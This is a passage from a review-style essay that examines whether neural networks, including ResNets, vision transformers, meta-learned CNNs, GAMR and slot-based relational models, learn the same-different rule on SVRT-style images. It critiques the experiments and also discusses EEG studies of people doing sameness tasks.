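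Another possibility is that the networks could compare shapes but could not process the unfamiliar images properly. To test this, Puebla and Bowers also trained them on every kind of shape to decide whether the lower shape lay to the right or left of the upper one, but provided same-different labels only for the original shapes. The networks learned the position task almost perfectly, but both ResNets still failed to transfer the same-different rule to lines and arrows.

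This shows that the networks could find the shapes in the unfamiliar images, but not that they could tell them apart, because judging position requires no detail about the outlines. A stricter control would have trained them to classify each shape, for instance by which way a bent line faces.

In the next experiment, networks trained on both tasks with all ten kinds of shape and then faced four new sets:

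- **Rectangles:** the "different" pair differs in either width or height, by at least 4 pixels.
- **Straight lines:** the "different" pair differs in length, also by at least 4 pixels.
- **Connected squares:** two squares touch at a corner, and the "different" pair has them joined at opposite corners.
- **Connected circles:** a large and a small circle touch, and the "different" pair has them in opposite orders.

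The networks reached an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8 on rectangles and did worse on the other three sets. Most of their errors were "different" pairs that they classified as "same".

The connected squares are especially informative because each one is a shape from the lines set with a horizontal line added. The networks had already trained on the lines set, where mirror images count as different, so the definition of "same" was settled. They separated the two categories well on the lines set but lost most of this ability when one stroke was added to each shape.

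Puebla and Bowers also tested Siamese networks, which receive each shape as a separate image. These networks still did poorly on lines and scrambled shapes after training on the irregular set alone, but they scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on connected squares after training on all ten sets. They could therefore detect the difference between those shapes, and much of the ordinary networks' difficulty came from having both shapes in one picture. The Siamese networks still did not transfer perfectly to all four new sets.

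### Twenty shapes are few enough to memorise

In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 20 smooth closed contours. The researchers made 20,000 images, each with two contours at varying positions and sizes. Matching contours could differ in size, which makes the rule closer to problem 19 than to problem 1.

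AlexNet, pretrained on ImageNet, scored 54.4% on held-out images when only its last layer was fine-tuned and 82.2% when all its weights were. The fully fine-tuned network's accuracy fell to 58% on new contours from the same generator and to 50% on rectangles, because it classified every pair of rectangles as "same". Each of these transfer tests had only 60 images, so the standard error for guessing is about 6.5 percentage points and 58% is not reliably above chance.

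AlexNet may have learned the particular contours instead of a rule. Twenty contours form only 20 matching pairs and 190 non-matching pairs, and the held-out images used those same pairs in new positions and sizes. The ordinary SVRT generator prevents this kind of memorization by drawing new shapes for every image.

Baker and colleagues also trained six people on 150 of the images, each shown for half a second. The participants were about 90% accurate by the second block of 50, and their accuracy did not fall significantly on new contours or rectangles.

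ResNet-50 hardly learned the training task. It scored 49.7% on held-out images after ten passes through the training set and 56.0% after 70 passes. Its later scores of 45% on new contours and 50% on rectangles therefore don't show whether the rule transfers to new shapes. In Funke and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-50 learned problem 1 almost perfectly, so its failure here probably reflects the training settings or the small number of contours. Baker and colleagues suggest that AlexNet benefited from its two fully connected layers before the output, which ResNet-50 lacks.

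The same paper tests two relations other than sameness, and transfer was poor on both. One task was to decide whether a red dot lay inside a closed contour, with 22 open fragments scattered around it. AlexNet scored 74% on held-out images and about 66% on two new kinds of shape, and follow-up tests indicated that it was not using enclosure to decide. In the other task, the category depended on which of two polygons had more sides. The networks learned this for polygons with three to five sides but performed at chance for polygons with six to ten.

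### Pretraining and the choice of training shapes

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found much better transfer with a vision transformer (ViT), which they compared with ResNet-50. A ViT cuts an image into patches and uses attention to relate any patch to any other from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network can relate distant regions only in its later layers.

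They also compared random starting weights with two kinds of pretraining, the usual classification of ImageNet photographs and CLIP, which trains a network to match 400 million images with their captions.

Tartaglini and colleagues trained each network on 6,400 images of one of four kinds of object: SVRT-style outlines with thicker lines, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of objects. They then tested it on all four kinds, using objects it had not seen. The table gives the median accuracy over five runs for the CLIP-pretrained networks.

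| Network | Training objects | Outlines | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Outlines | 97.7% | 82.9% | 86.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Characters | 82.1% | 97.4% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Coloured shapes | 56.0% | 78.1% | 98.1% | 96.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 50.1% | 59.3% | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| ViT | Outlines | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
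| ViT | Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| ViT | Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT | Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The ViT trained on outlines did best, averaging 97.8% on the other three kinds, although one of its five runs transferred much less well. The best convolutional network was the ResNet trained on characters, which averaged 88.9%.

Both networks transferred better from plain shapes to colourful ones than from colourful to plain. A network trained on coloured objects can compare colours and textures and ignore outlines. Tartaglini and colleagues confirmed this with pairs that matched in colour and texture but not in shape. A CLIP-pretrained ViT trained on coloured shapes classified 89% of these pairs as "same". After training on the same shapes in plain grey, it did so for only 2%.

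Pretraining was essential with so few training images. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights memorised them, reaching zero training loss but staying at chance on new outlines. Messina and colleagues' ResNets also started from random weights, but they had 400,000 training images. The ViT has almost four times as many weights as ResNet-50, but size alone probably does not explain its advantage. An ImageNet-pretrained ViT also did better than ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network of about the same size, on new objects of the same kind as those in training.

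In these tests on outlines, characters and other objects, "same" always meant identical pixels, so a network might have compared small patches of pixels instead of whole objects. To check, Tartaglini and colleagues made 1,024 realistic images of three-dimensional objects on a table, with the two objects in each image rotated independently. The CLIP-pretrained ViTs scored between 80% and 90% without further training, while the CLIP-pretrained ResNets did not transfer consistently.

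### How alike two shapes must be to count as the same

Tartaglini and colleagues also tested their best network, the CLIP-pretrained ViT trained on outlines, on Puebla and Bowers's sets. Its AUC was perfect or nearly perfect on seven of the nine original sets, but it failed on the other two, lines and arrows. On the four harder sets, it was at chance on connected squares, slightly above chance on rectangles and straight lines, and well above chance on connected circles.

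*Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* reports a lower figure for a network of the same type, an average accuracy of 72.7% on all 13 sets. The two results are closer than they look, because a network that scored 100% on seven sets and 50% on the other six would average 77%. The 2024 paper also criticises Tartaglini and colleagues for leaving out the four hardest sets, but a later revision of their paper includes them.

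On those four sets, the ViT classified almost every image as "same". Tartaglini and colleagues think it learned a similarity threshold from outlines that rarely resemble each other, and answers "same" for any pair above that threshold. Two rectangles that differ by a few pixels would be above it. The network's scores support this explanation. Its average "same" score was 3.82 for identical rectangles and 3.45 for different ones, so it detected some of the difference but not enough to change its answer.

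Mirror images explain other errors. When Tartaglini and colleagues replaced the "different" pairs with mirrored copies, the ViT's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on outlines and from 97.7% to 51.6% on characters. Messina and colleagues' networks also classified mirrored copies as the same after training on problem 21. In the lines, connected-squares and connected-circles sets, every "different" pair is a mirrored pair. Training only on problem 1 does not teach a network to classify such pairs as different, so its failures on those three sets are weak evidence that it has not learned the same-different relation.

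This defence does not cover the result on an earlier lines set used in *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?* (Puebla and Bowers, 2021). Each object in that set was a pair of parallel vertical lines. The "different" objects had different gaps between their lines, so they were not mirror images, and ResNet-50 still did poorly.

The ViT comes closer to the standard than any convolutional network in these studies, because it handled most new kinds of shape without labelled examples. It does not fully meet the standard, because it does not reliably distinguish rectangles or straight lines of different sizes. These count as different under the rule of problem 1, and people can easily see the difference.

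### Meta-learning with the same images

*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, by Max Gupta and three colleagues, again tests the small networks of 2018, which have two, four or six convolutional layers and no pretraining. Its ten same-different tasks are the original problem 1 and the nine altered versions that Puebla and Bowers made.

In ordinary training, one set of weights φ has to work for every kind of shape. If L_t is the loss on kind t, training tries to minimise

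Σ L_t(φ),

where the sum runs over the ten kinds. This method left the networks near chance on most kinds, although the two-layer network reached 99% on scrambled shapes and 80% on lines.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that these two sets were easier because they contain only straight lines and right angles. The scrambled set also allows a shortcut. Every "different" image includes a polygon in pieces and no "same" image does, so a network can classify the images by detecting a broken polygon, without comparing shapes.

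Meta-learning instead tries to minimise

Σ L_t(φ_t), where φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ).

Here θ stands for the starting weights and φ_t for the weights after practice on shapes of kind t. Each round of training, called an episode, has an inner loop and an outer loop. The inner loop adjusts the weights of a copy of the network on the labelled practice images, half "same" and half "different", with a step size α of 0.01. The outer loop changes θ so that a copy adjusted this way would do better on the question images, which show the same kind of shape. Its learning rate is 0.0001.

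A short calculation shows why this might favour a general rule. Let P be the loss on the practice images and Q the loss on the questions. For a small α,

Q(θ − α∇P(θ)) ≈ Q(θ) − α∇Q(θ)·∇P(θ).

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second lowers the total when the practice images and the questions push the weights in the same direction. Learning the details of one arrow does little for the next pair of arrows, but improving the comparison helps with both. Gupta and colleagues offer a similar explanation in words, though they did not look inside the networks to confirm it.

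The program generated 1,000 episodes for each kind of shape. For ordinary training, Gupta and colleagues pooled all the practice and question images from those episodes, so both methods used the same images and labels. The six-layer network's success on all ten kinds, described earlier, therefore came from the method, not from extra training data.

For each of the ten kinds of shape, they then meta-trained the six-layer network on the other nine and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was about 95% or higher for all but arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. It was lowest for lines, but still consistently above chance.

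### Labelled examples at test time

Gupta and colleagues compare this result with those of the ResNets that Puebla and Bowers had trained on nine kinds of shape and tested on the tenth. They conclude that their much smaller networks did better on all three of the hardest sets, but the two tests are not equivalent.

In a meta-learning test, the network adjusts its weights on labelled practice images before it classifies the test images. Gupta and colleagues kept the same settings when they left one kind of shape out of training, and they describe no test without practice images. The network therefore almost certainly received a few labelled examples of the unseen shape, probably between four and ten. The ResNets received no same-different labels for that shape.

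Those labels could make a considerable difference. A few examples from the lines set can show that mirror images count as different, which the other sets do not make clear. They can also shift the threshold between "same" and "different", although the AUC scores for the ResNets do not depend on that threshold. But a brief adjustment on ten images could hardly teach a network to compare shapes from scratch, since ordinary training on about 100,000 images had failed to do so. Most of the ability must therefore already have been in the starting weights.

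The experiment therefore shows that a small convolutional network can learn to apply the rule to a new kind of shape from a few examples, but not that it can do so without examples, as the standard requires. A fair comparison would also test the meta-trained network without its practice images and fine-tune a ResNet on the same ten labelled images.

### Other results from 2025 and 2026

In a conference report, *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties*, Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2025) tested a Siamese network built from two copies of AlexNet. Pairs of objects could match in colour, texture or shape, and each training condition used two of these properties. With new colours and textures, the network scored at most 62%, and none of its other transfer scores exceeded 55%. People scored about 80% on new examples after 256 training trials. The network learned best when shape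 was irrelevant, while people learned better when shape mattered. This extends the earlier AlexNet result to a network that receives the two objects separately, but AlexNet is an old design, so the result is weak evidence about newer networks.

Tong and Pehlevan reached a more favourable conclusion about simple networks whose hidden units change substantially during training. They propose three signs of a conceptual solution: the network forms internal representations of sameness and difference, it learns from few distinct items, and irrelevant details such as image size do not affect it. For a task in which each item is a list of random numbers, they estimate the accuracy on new items after training on L different ones as

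½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 91% for three training items and 97% for five, and their simulations agree closely with the formula.

These networks learned a rule that worked for items they had never seen, unlike AlexNet with Baker and colleagues' contours. But the new items came from the same source as the training items, so this was an in-distribution test. A harder test used small photographs from 100 classes. Two pictures counted as "same" if they belonged to the same class, and the test classes were new. The networks that changed most during training did worst on this test, possibly because they had overfitted.

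*Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) presents a model that separates objects before comparing them. On a task that involves several relations at once, the model still loses about as much accuracy on unseen shapes as transformer-based models do.

In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) tested whether large vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, match pictures by the objects in them or by the relation between the objects. The models included versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Larger and more capable models chose the relation more often, and models chose it more often when the objects had no visual noise. The researchers also found that early processing inside the models grouped images by the appearance of their objects, while later processing grouped them by relation.

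## Adding attention and separate object representations

Kim and colleagues' Siamese network learned the same-different rule easily, but only because they had put each item in its own image. Later models have to find the shapes themselves. Some use attention, which gives certain locations or features more weight than others. Others build a separate representation of each object. Researchers tested most of these models with 500 to 10,000 training images per problem, a range in which ResNets trained from scratch do badly on many same-different problems.

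### Self-attention inside a ResNet-50

After their experiment with plain ResNets, Vaishnav and colleagues added a self-attention module to ResNet-50. Self-attention takes a set of items, each described by a list of numbers, and lets every item draw information from every other. The module computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each item, all of them lists of numbers. If queries and keys have d numbers each, the new description of item i is

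Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d).

The weights aᵢⱼ sum to 1, and item i takes most from the items whose keys match its query. A convolution uses the same weights for every image, and they cover only a small neighbourhood.

The attention module can attend over locations or features, depending on how its input is arranged. Partway through a ResNet, the image has become a feature map with height H, width W and C channels, one for each filter. Vaishnav's group reshaped this map into a C × HW table for spatial attention, so that the module attended over the HW locations, and into an HW × C table for feature-based attention, so that it attended over the C channels. Spatial attention can link a point on one shape directly to a point on another. Feature-based attention can strengthen a filter's output, such as its response to sharp corners, across the whole image.

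The researchers used validation accuracy to choose where to place each module. Spatial attention worked best after the second of the network's four blocks of layers, and feature-based attention worked best after the third. In a standard ResNet-50 with 256 × 256 images, the feature map after the second block has 32 × 32 = 1,024 locations, and the feature map after the third has 1,024 channels.

Spatial attention improved accuracy on every problem at all five training-set sizes. How much each kind of attention helped depended on which of the four groups from the earlier clustering a problem belonged to:

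| Group | Examples | More helpful kind of attention | Training images at which it helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder same-different | 7, 21 | Feature-based | 5,000 and 10,000 |
| Easier same-different | 1, 5, 20 | Spatial | 500 and 1,000 |
| Harder spatial-relation | 9, 12, 23 | Spatial | 500 and 1,000 |
| Easier spatial-relation | 2, 4, 11 | Little benefit from either | The plain ResNet already did well |

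Vaishnav and colleagues argue that the groups differ in the kind of attention they require. For each problem, they divided the attention network's accuracy by the plain network's at each of five training-set sizes and fitted a straight line to the ratios. They then compared the slopes with the two main patterns of variation in the plain ResNets' scores, which together account for about 93% of the variance. The slopes for feature-based attention correlated more strongly with the first pattern (0.65, against 0.47 for spatial attention), while the slopes for spatial attention correlated more strongly with the second (−0.65, against −0.49 for feature-based attention).

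With only 23 problems, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The slope is also a poor measure of how much attention helps. If attention raised accuracy by a fifth at every training-set size, the slope would be zero, just as it would if attention made no difference.

### Does attention help to find the rule?

Vaishnav and colleagues tested whether the attention module helps simply by adding capacity to the network. They used the pretraining experiment described earlier, in which a ResNet-50 without attention first learned the look of SVRT shapes from images with shuffled labels. This network learned new problems from about as few images as the attention networks did. The researchers conclude that attention helps a network discover abstract rules and does not merely add capacity.

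This conclusion does not follow from the experiment. A network cannot learn a rule from shuffled labels, so the pretrained network's advantage must come from its features. If attention gives a similar advantage, the simplest explanation is that attention also improves the features. Another result in the preprint also supports this explanation, since the slopes for pretraining correlated at 0.90 with those for spatial attention and at about 0.60 with those for feature-based attention. The preprint first interprets the 0.90 correlation as a sign that spatial attention improves features, and a few lines later as a sign that it helps the network find the rule.

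The attention module's extra weights are unlikely to explain the improvement. Vaishnav and Serre (2022), in *GAMR*, give about 24 million weights for the ResNet-50 with attention and 23 million for the plain one, an increase of about 4%. This is the best evidence available without a direct test, which would replace the attention module with ordinary layers containing the same number of weights. It remains unclear whether attention helps with the features, the rule or both.

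Attention does not guarantee success either. Vaishnav and colleagues also trained a vision transformer with about 21 million weights. Even with 100,000 training images, it did badly on most of the problems that are hard for ResNets. In *Recurrent Vision Transformer for Solving Visual Reasoning Problems* (2021), Messina and colleagues adapted the vision transformer to pass information through a transformer block repeatedly. They tested it on problems 1, 5, 20 and 21, the same four they used for their ResNets. Vaishnav and Serre report that spatial attention and feedback connections helped this transformer learn visual relations.

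### GAMR

Self-attention processes all locations at once. The Guided Attention Model for (visual) Reasoning (GAMR), which Vaishnav and Serre designed for small training sets, attends to one part of the image after another and stores what it finds. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional encoder turns a 128 × 128 image into an 8 × 8 map, with 128 numbers at each of the 64 locations.
2. A recurrent network, called the controller, produces a query.
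3. The model adds the query to the numbers at each location and normalises the result to get a weight for every location. A weighted sum over the map then gives one list of 128 numbers.
4. The model stores this list in a memory bank, and the controller uses the contents of the memory to form its next query. Steps 2 to 4 run four times.
5. A small network processes every pair of stored lists and adds up the results. The final layers combine this sum with the controller's last output to produce the answer.

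GAMR's last step is a relation network, like the one Kim and colleagues tested. A relation network applied to all 64 locations processes 64² = 4,096 pairs, while GAMR processes only 4² = 16.

GAMR has about 6.6 million weights, which are initialized randomly. With 500 training images, it scored about 15 percentage points higher on same-different problems than the ResNet-50 with self-attention. Vaishnav and Serre also replaced parts of the model and retrained it on 1,000 images per problem. The full model scored 82% on same-different problems. In relative terms, this was 11.1% higher than a version with self-attention and 35.6% higher than a version without attention or memory, which implies that those versions scored about 74% and 61%. On spatial-relation problems, the advantages were only 4.5% and 10.4%. All three versions use the same encoder, so comparing them provides better evidence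 for guided attention than comparing GAMR with ResNets.

#### Transfer between problems

Vaishnav and Serre then trained GAMR on 10,000 images of one problem and tested it on another with a related rule, without further training. They tested nine such pairs. The table shows some of the results.

| Training problem | Test problem | GAMR | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two identical shapes) | 5 (two identical pairs) | 72.1% | 73.0% |
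| 1 | 15 (four identical shapes in a square) | 92.5% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 92.6% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 15 | 84.4% | 50.0% |
| 21 (a scaled and turned copy) | 15 | 90.5% | 49.8% |

They attribute ResNet-50's chance performance to memorising features of the training problem. It was at chance on four of the nine pairs, but two of those involved training on problems 7 and 21, which ResNets do not fully learn from 10,000 images. A network that has not learned the first problem has nothing to transfer. The result for problems 5 and 15 is more convincing, because the same ResNet scored 92.3% on problem 1 and so must have learned something about sameness.

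Another experiment tested whether GAMR can combine rules. The model first learned problem 1 (sameness) and problem 10 (four shapes in a square). It then needed only ten images per category to learn problem 15, which involves both. As a control, Vaishnav and Serre trained GAMR on problems 5 and 17 first instead, and it stayed at chance on problem 15. They take this as evidence that the model reuses rules it has learned.

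The transfer results weaken this argument. GAMR scored 92.5% on problem 15 after training only on problem 1, so it did not need to combine two rules. The control result is also puzzling, because GAMR scored 84.4% on problem 15 after training only on problem 5.

GAMR's accuracy on a learned rule also depends on image size. After training on 128 × 128 images of problem 1, it scored 97.3% on new images of that size but only 75.1% on 192 × 192 images. Vaishnav and Serre list this result as evidence of robustness, although the error rate rose from about 3% to 25%.

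### Glimpses of one object at a time

Two models in this literature are called OCRA. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* (Adeli, Ahn and Zelinsky, 2023) introduces one of them, object-centric recurrent attention, which takes a series of glimpses of the image.

For each glimpse, the model sets the position and size of a window on the image. The glimpse always has 18 × 18 values, so a larger window shows more of the image in less detail. A small convolutional network and a recurrent layer process the glimpse and pass the result to four capsules. Each capsule is a vector that describes an object, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the object is present. Only the most active capsule passes its contents to a decoder, which keeps information from earlier glimpses, sets the next window and redraws part of the image. After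 ten glimpses, the model answers "same" or "different" according to which of two designated capsules has been more active overall. Training adjusts the model to answer correctly and to redraw the image accurately.

Adeli and colleagues tested the model on problem 1 only, using 60,000 images for training and validation. It scored 99.1%. Accuracy fell to 91.4% when they replaced the capsules with ordinary layers, and to 92.1% when they removed the feedback from the decoder to the encoder. Both parts therefore improved the model's accuracy, but a ResNet-18, which has neither, also scored 99.1%. The experiment also doesn't show how well the model learns from a small training set.

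The model had a clearer advantage on new shapes. After training on nine kinds of shape, it did better than ResNet-18 on most of four unseen kinds, but *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* describes its same-different generalisation as limited. Adeli and colleagues also note that it redrew the new shapes less accurately.

A model that takes glimpses can still do poorly on even the easiest problems. When Vaishnav and Serre trained an older glimpse-based model on 500 images of problem 2, it scored between 59% and 71%, depending on the number of glimpses. A pretrained ResNet-50 learns this problem from 100 images.

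### Slots and the relational bottleneck

The second OCRA, object-centric relational abstraction, comes from Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*. It divides the image into objects first and compares them afterwards:

1. A convolutional encoder computes a list of features for each location.
2. Six slots, which start as random lists of numbers, compete for the locations through a form of attention. After three rounds, each slot ideally covers one shape.
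3. For each slot k, the model computes one list of numbers for appearance, zₖ, and another for position, mₖ.
4. For each pair of slots, k and l, it computes a comparison, rₖₗ = (zₖW · zₗW)u + mₖV + mₗV, where W, V and u are learned weights.
5. A transformer processes all the comparisons and gives the answer.

The dot product in step 4 is a single number, and it is the only information the transformer receives about the two shapes' appearance, apart from what the positions might reveal. For two lists of a given length, the dot product is largest when the lists are identical, so matching shapes get a high value whatever they look like. The transformer never receives the shapes' outlines, so it cannot learn that a particular outline usually means "same".

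Webb and colleagues call this restriction a relational bottleneck. It should help a model apply a rule to unfamiliar shapes if the encoder can still describe them. The researchers process the positions with only a linear function, because a more complex one might extract information about shape, which the bottleneck is meant to keep out.

The positions are necessary because slots come in random order. Without them, the transformer would receive information about how similar two objects were but not which objects they were. ESBN and CoRelNet, two earlier models with a relational bottleneck, lack these position labels. When Webb and colleagues gave them the same slots, neither exceeded 58% on same-different problems.

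Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024), in *Slot Abstractors*, keep the slots but build the bottleneck into the attention mechanism. Their model begins with a table s that contains only the objects' positions. Each layer then computes

softmax((zW_q)(zW_k)ᵀ/√D) s W_v,

where z contains the objects' appearance features, D is the number of features per object, and the W's are learned weights. This is the self-attention formula with one change. Queries and keys come from the appearance features, while values come from s. Appearance therefore determines how much each object takes from the others, but the features themselves never enter s. Each layer does this several times in parallel with different weights, so the model can represent several relations at once. Further layers of ordinary self-attention then allow it to compare relations with one another.

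The design also reduces computation. With N slots, Webb's OCRA forms about N² comparisons, and its transformer relates all of them to one another, so the computation grows as N⁴, compared with N² in a Slot Abstractor. The difference hardly matters for the SVRT, which needs only six slots. But on a set of matrix puzzles with 144 slots, OCRA did not fit into 80 gigabytes of memory even with one puzzle at a time.

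### Accuracy with 500 and 1,000 images

The table below gives the average accuracy Mondal and colleagues report for these models on each family of problems. They count problem 13 as same-different and problem 15 as spatial. "On slots" means a model received the slots from Webb's encoder instead of the image.

| Model | Encoder pretrained on SVRT images | Same-different, 500 images | Same-different, 1,000 | Spatial-relation, 500 | Spatial-relation, 1,000 |
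|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 55.0% | 56.9% | 85.2% | 94.9% |
| ResNet-50 with self-attention | No | 62.3% | 68.8% | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| GAMR | No | 76.8% | 82.1% | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| GAMR on slots | Yes | 63.1% | 66.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Relation network on slots | Yes | 71.5% | 81.8% | 91.7% | 96.2% |
| Transformer on slots | Yes | 76.5% | 89.9% | 94.1% | 97.9% |
| OCRA from Webb and colleagues | Yes | 79.9% | 90.3% | 89.3% | 95.0% |
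| Slot Abstractor | Yes | 82.2% | 91.9% | 91.7% | 97.3% |

The Slot Abstractor did best on same-different problems, and GAMR did best on spatial-relation problems. Across all 23 problems, both averaged about 87% with 500 images. With 1,000 images, the Slot Abstractor averaged about 95% and GAMR 91%.

Small differences in the table mean little, because each score comes from one trained network per problem. Training also differed between models. GAMR and the slot models trained on randomly flipped images, but Vaishnav and colleagues say they did not alter the images for their ResNets. GAMR made at most 100 passes through its training images, while Webb's OCRA made 2,000.

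The relational bottleneck may be a disadvantage on spatial-relation problems. Webb's OCRA scored below the transformer applied to slots at both training-set sizes, and the two models differ mainly in the bottleneck. A slot's position list is an average over the area that the slot covers, so it mostly reflects the shape's centre. A model also needs to know how far the outlines of two shapes extend to tell whether they touch, as in problems 3 and 11, and the bottleneck removes most of that information. The published averages do not show whether those problems caused the difference.

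### Architecture or pretraining?

The training-set sizes in the table leave out the images used to pretrain the slot encoder. Webb and colleagues pretrained it to reconstruct SVRT images, using 500 or 1,000 from each of the 23 problems. A slot model listed with 500 training images therefore uses an encoder trained on 11,500 images, without their labels, in almost 6,000 passes through the set. Mondal and colleagues reuse the same encoder. GAMR and the ResNets in the table were not pretrained this way.

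Webb and colleagues justify pretraining by arguing that people don't learn to see from scratch for each new task. That is reasonable for a model of human learning, but pretraining makes it harder to tell how much the architecture contributes.

The transformer on slots is the best control for Webb's OCRA because it has the same pretrained encoder but no relational bottleneck. On same-different problems, OCRA scored less than half a percentage point higher with 1,000 training images and about three points higher with 500. Across all 23 problems, the transformer was slightly better at both training set sizes, averaging 94.0% against OCRA's 92.8% with 1,000 images. The SVRT results therefore provide little evidence that the bottleneck itself helps.

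The bottleneck helps more when the test objects are unfamiliar. Webb and colleagues also used the Abstract Reasoning Tasks (ART), which are built from 100 written characters. In the hardest version of the same-different task, the models trained on five characters and were tested on the other 95. OCRA scored 88.0%, compared with 68.5% for the transformer on slots. When all 100 characters appeared in training, OCRA scored 97.3% and the transformer 98.5%. The SVRT is more like this easier version, because models train on a wide variety of shapes and the test shapes come from the same generator.

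Pretraining alone does not explain the slot models' success, because accuracy also depends on how well the later stages suit the representation they receive. With the same pretrained encoder and 1,000 labelled images, accuracy on same-different problems ranged from 52% for ESBN to 92% for the Slot Abstractor. GAMR's accuracy fell from 82% with its own encoder to 67% with slots.

Pretraining can also help a great deal without changing the architecture. Funke and colleagues' ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet photographs, averaged 79% on same-different problems after training on 1,000 images. The ResNet-50 in the table, which started from random weights, scored 57%, and GAMR, which was designed for visual reasoning, scored 82%. The comparison is rough, because Funke and colleagues made more passes through the images and the 79% comes from a slightly different grouping of the problems.

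Webb and colleagues removed individual parts of their model on only two of the ART tasks. Training the slots without pretraining reduced accuracy from 85% to 59% on one task and from 93% to 53% on the other. Removing the bottleneck reduced it to 64% and 77%, respectively, so pretraining mattered more on both. To separate the two effects on the SVRT, researchers would need to train Webb's OCRA and the Slot Abstractor without pretraining, and to pretrain the encoders of GAMR and ResNet-50 on the same 11,500 images.

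## What studies of people add

Many of the models that separate shapes, or attend to them one at a time, follow a theory about human vision. Kim and colleagues argued in 2018 that their networks had difficulty with sameness because the networks lacked mechanisms that brains have. Since then, researchers have recorded people's brain activity during a sameness task and measured how they learn the SVRT's rules. Other researchers dispute that networks' failures reveal anything about human vision.

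### From network failures to feedback

Kim and colleagues note that their networks did badly on same-different problems even after a million training images, while monkeys, birds, rats and even insects can learn an abstract relation from some objects and apply it to new ones. Newly hatched ducklings can imprint on sameness after a single example. The networks were purely feedforward, unlike brains, which have many feedback connections.

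Their other main evidence is the Siamese network, which learned the sameness rule easily once each item had its own image. But this network is also feedforward, so it shows that separating the objects helps, not that separating them requires feedback.

For that step, Kim and colleagues rely on earlier research on vision. A single feedforward pass through the visual cortex seems to be enough to detect what kind of object a scene contains, but it locates the object only roughly. People need attention to locate an object among others and to judge how two objects in a cluttered scene are related. Brain imaging also links Raven's Progressive Matrices to working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it.

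Attention and working memory could make stored templates unnecessary. A person could attend to one shape, remember it, then attend to the other and compare them. These steps would work wherever the shapes were, whereas a network that relies on subtraction templates needs a different template for each displacement between the shapes. Kim and colleagues conclude that attention, working memory and perceptual grouping "may be the key components" of human visual reasoning.

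### Brain activity during a sameness task

If judging sameness requires extra processing, brain activity should differ between a sameness task and a spatial one. Alamia, Luo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning*, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. The team included all three researchers who wrote the 2018 study.

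Twenty-eight people aged 21 to 34 took part, 14 in a pilot experiment and 14 in the main one. On each trial, two hexominoes (figures made of six joined squares) appeared on opposite sides of the screen for 30 milliseconds. Participants reported whether the shapes were the same in half of the blocks, and whether they were aligned more horizontally or more vertically in the other half. They could not answer until one second after the shapes appeared, so the brain activity involved in pressing a key fell outside the period being analyzed.

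In the pilot, people were more accurate on the sameness task, so a difference in brain activity between the tasks could have come from their difficulty. In the main experiment, an adaptive procedure kept accuracy on both tasks at about 80%. It made the sameness task harder by moving the shapes away from the centre of the screen, and the spatial task harder by bringing their alignment closer to a 45° diagonal. In each block, it adjusted only the current task's setting and kept the other at its previous value, so the images remained similar across tasks.

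The results were about three times as likely if the tasks did not differ as if they did (the Bayes factors were 0.36 for accuracy and 0.32 for response time). But the response times are not very informative, because everyone had to wait before answering.

Alamia and colleagues found two differences in brain activity:

- **Evoked potentials**, the average voltage changes after a stimulus, were larger in the sameness task over the central and rear parts of the head. This difference began 250 milliseconds after the shapes appeared and lasted until participants could answer. Over the front of the head, the difference was in the opposite direction from 750 milliseconds onwards.
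- **Oscillations** between 16 and 24 cycles per second, in the low beta band, were stronger in the sameness task from 250 to 950 milliseconds. The difference was greatest over the rear of the head.

The effect size for the oscillations (the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people) was 0.69. In the pilot it was 1.82, at slightly lower frequencies. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers calculated them only for the times and frequencies where they had already found a significant difference.

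In the pilot, beta activity was higher during the sameness task even though that task was easier, so greater difficulty cannot have caused the increase. But the effect was much smaller once the tasks were equally difficult, so the difference in difficulty may have contributed to the pilot result in some other way. With only 14 people in each group, part of the drop could also be due to chance.

### What the recordings can show about feedback

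Alamia and colleagues interpret the beta activity as a sign of recurrent processing, in which signals pass through the same circuits repeatedly. Earlier studies had linked beta oscillations to attention and working memory. However, EEG cannot identify the computation behind a signal or show that the task requires it. The researchers say they did not aim to identify the precise computations, and they describe the role of attention and working memory as speculation.

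They also suggest that the sameness task might take up more working memory than the spatial task. In the spatial task, a person could treat the two shapes as a single group and judge its orientation, but the sameness task requires keeping the shapes separate.

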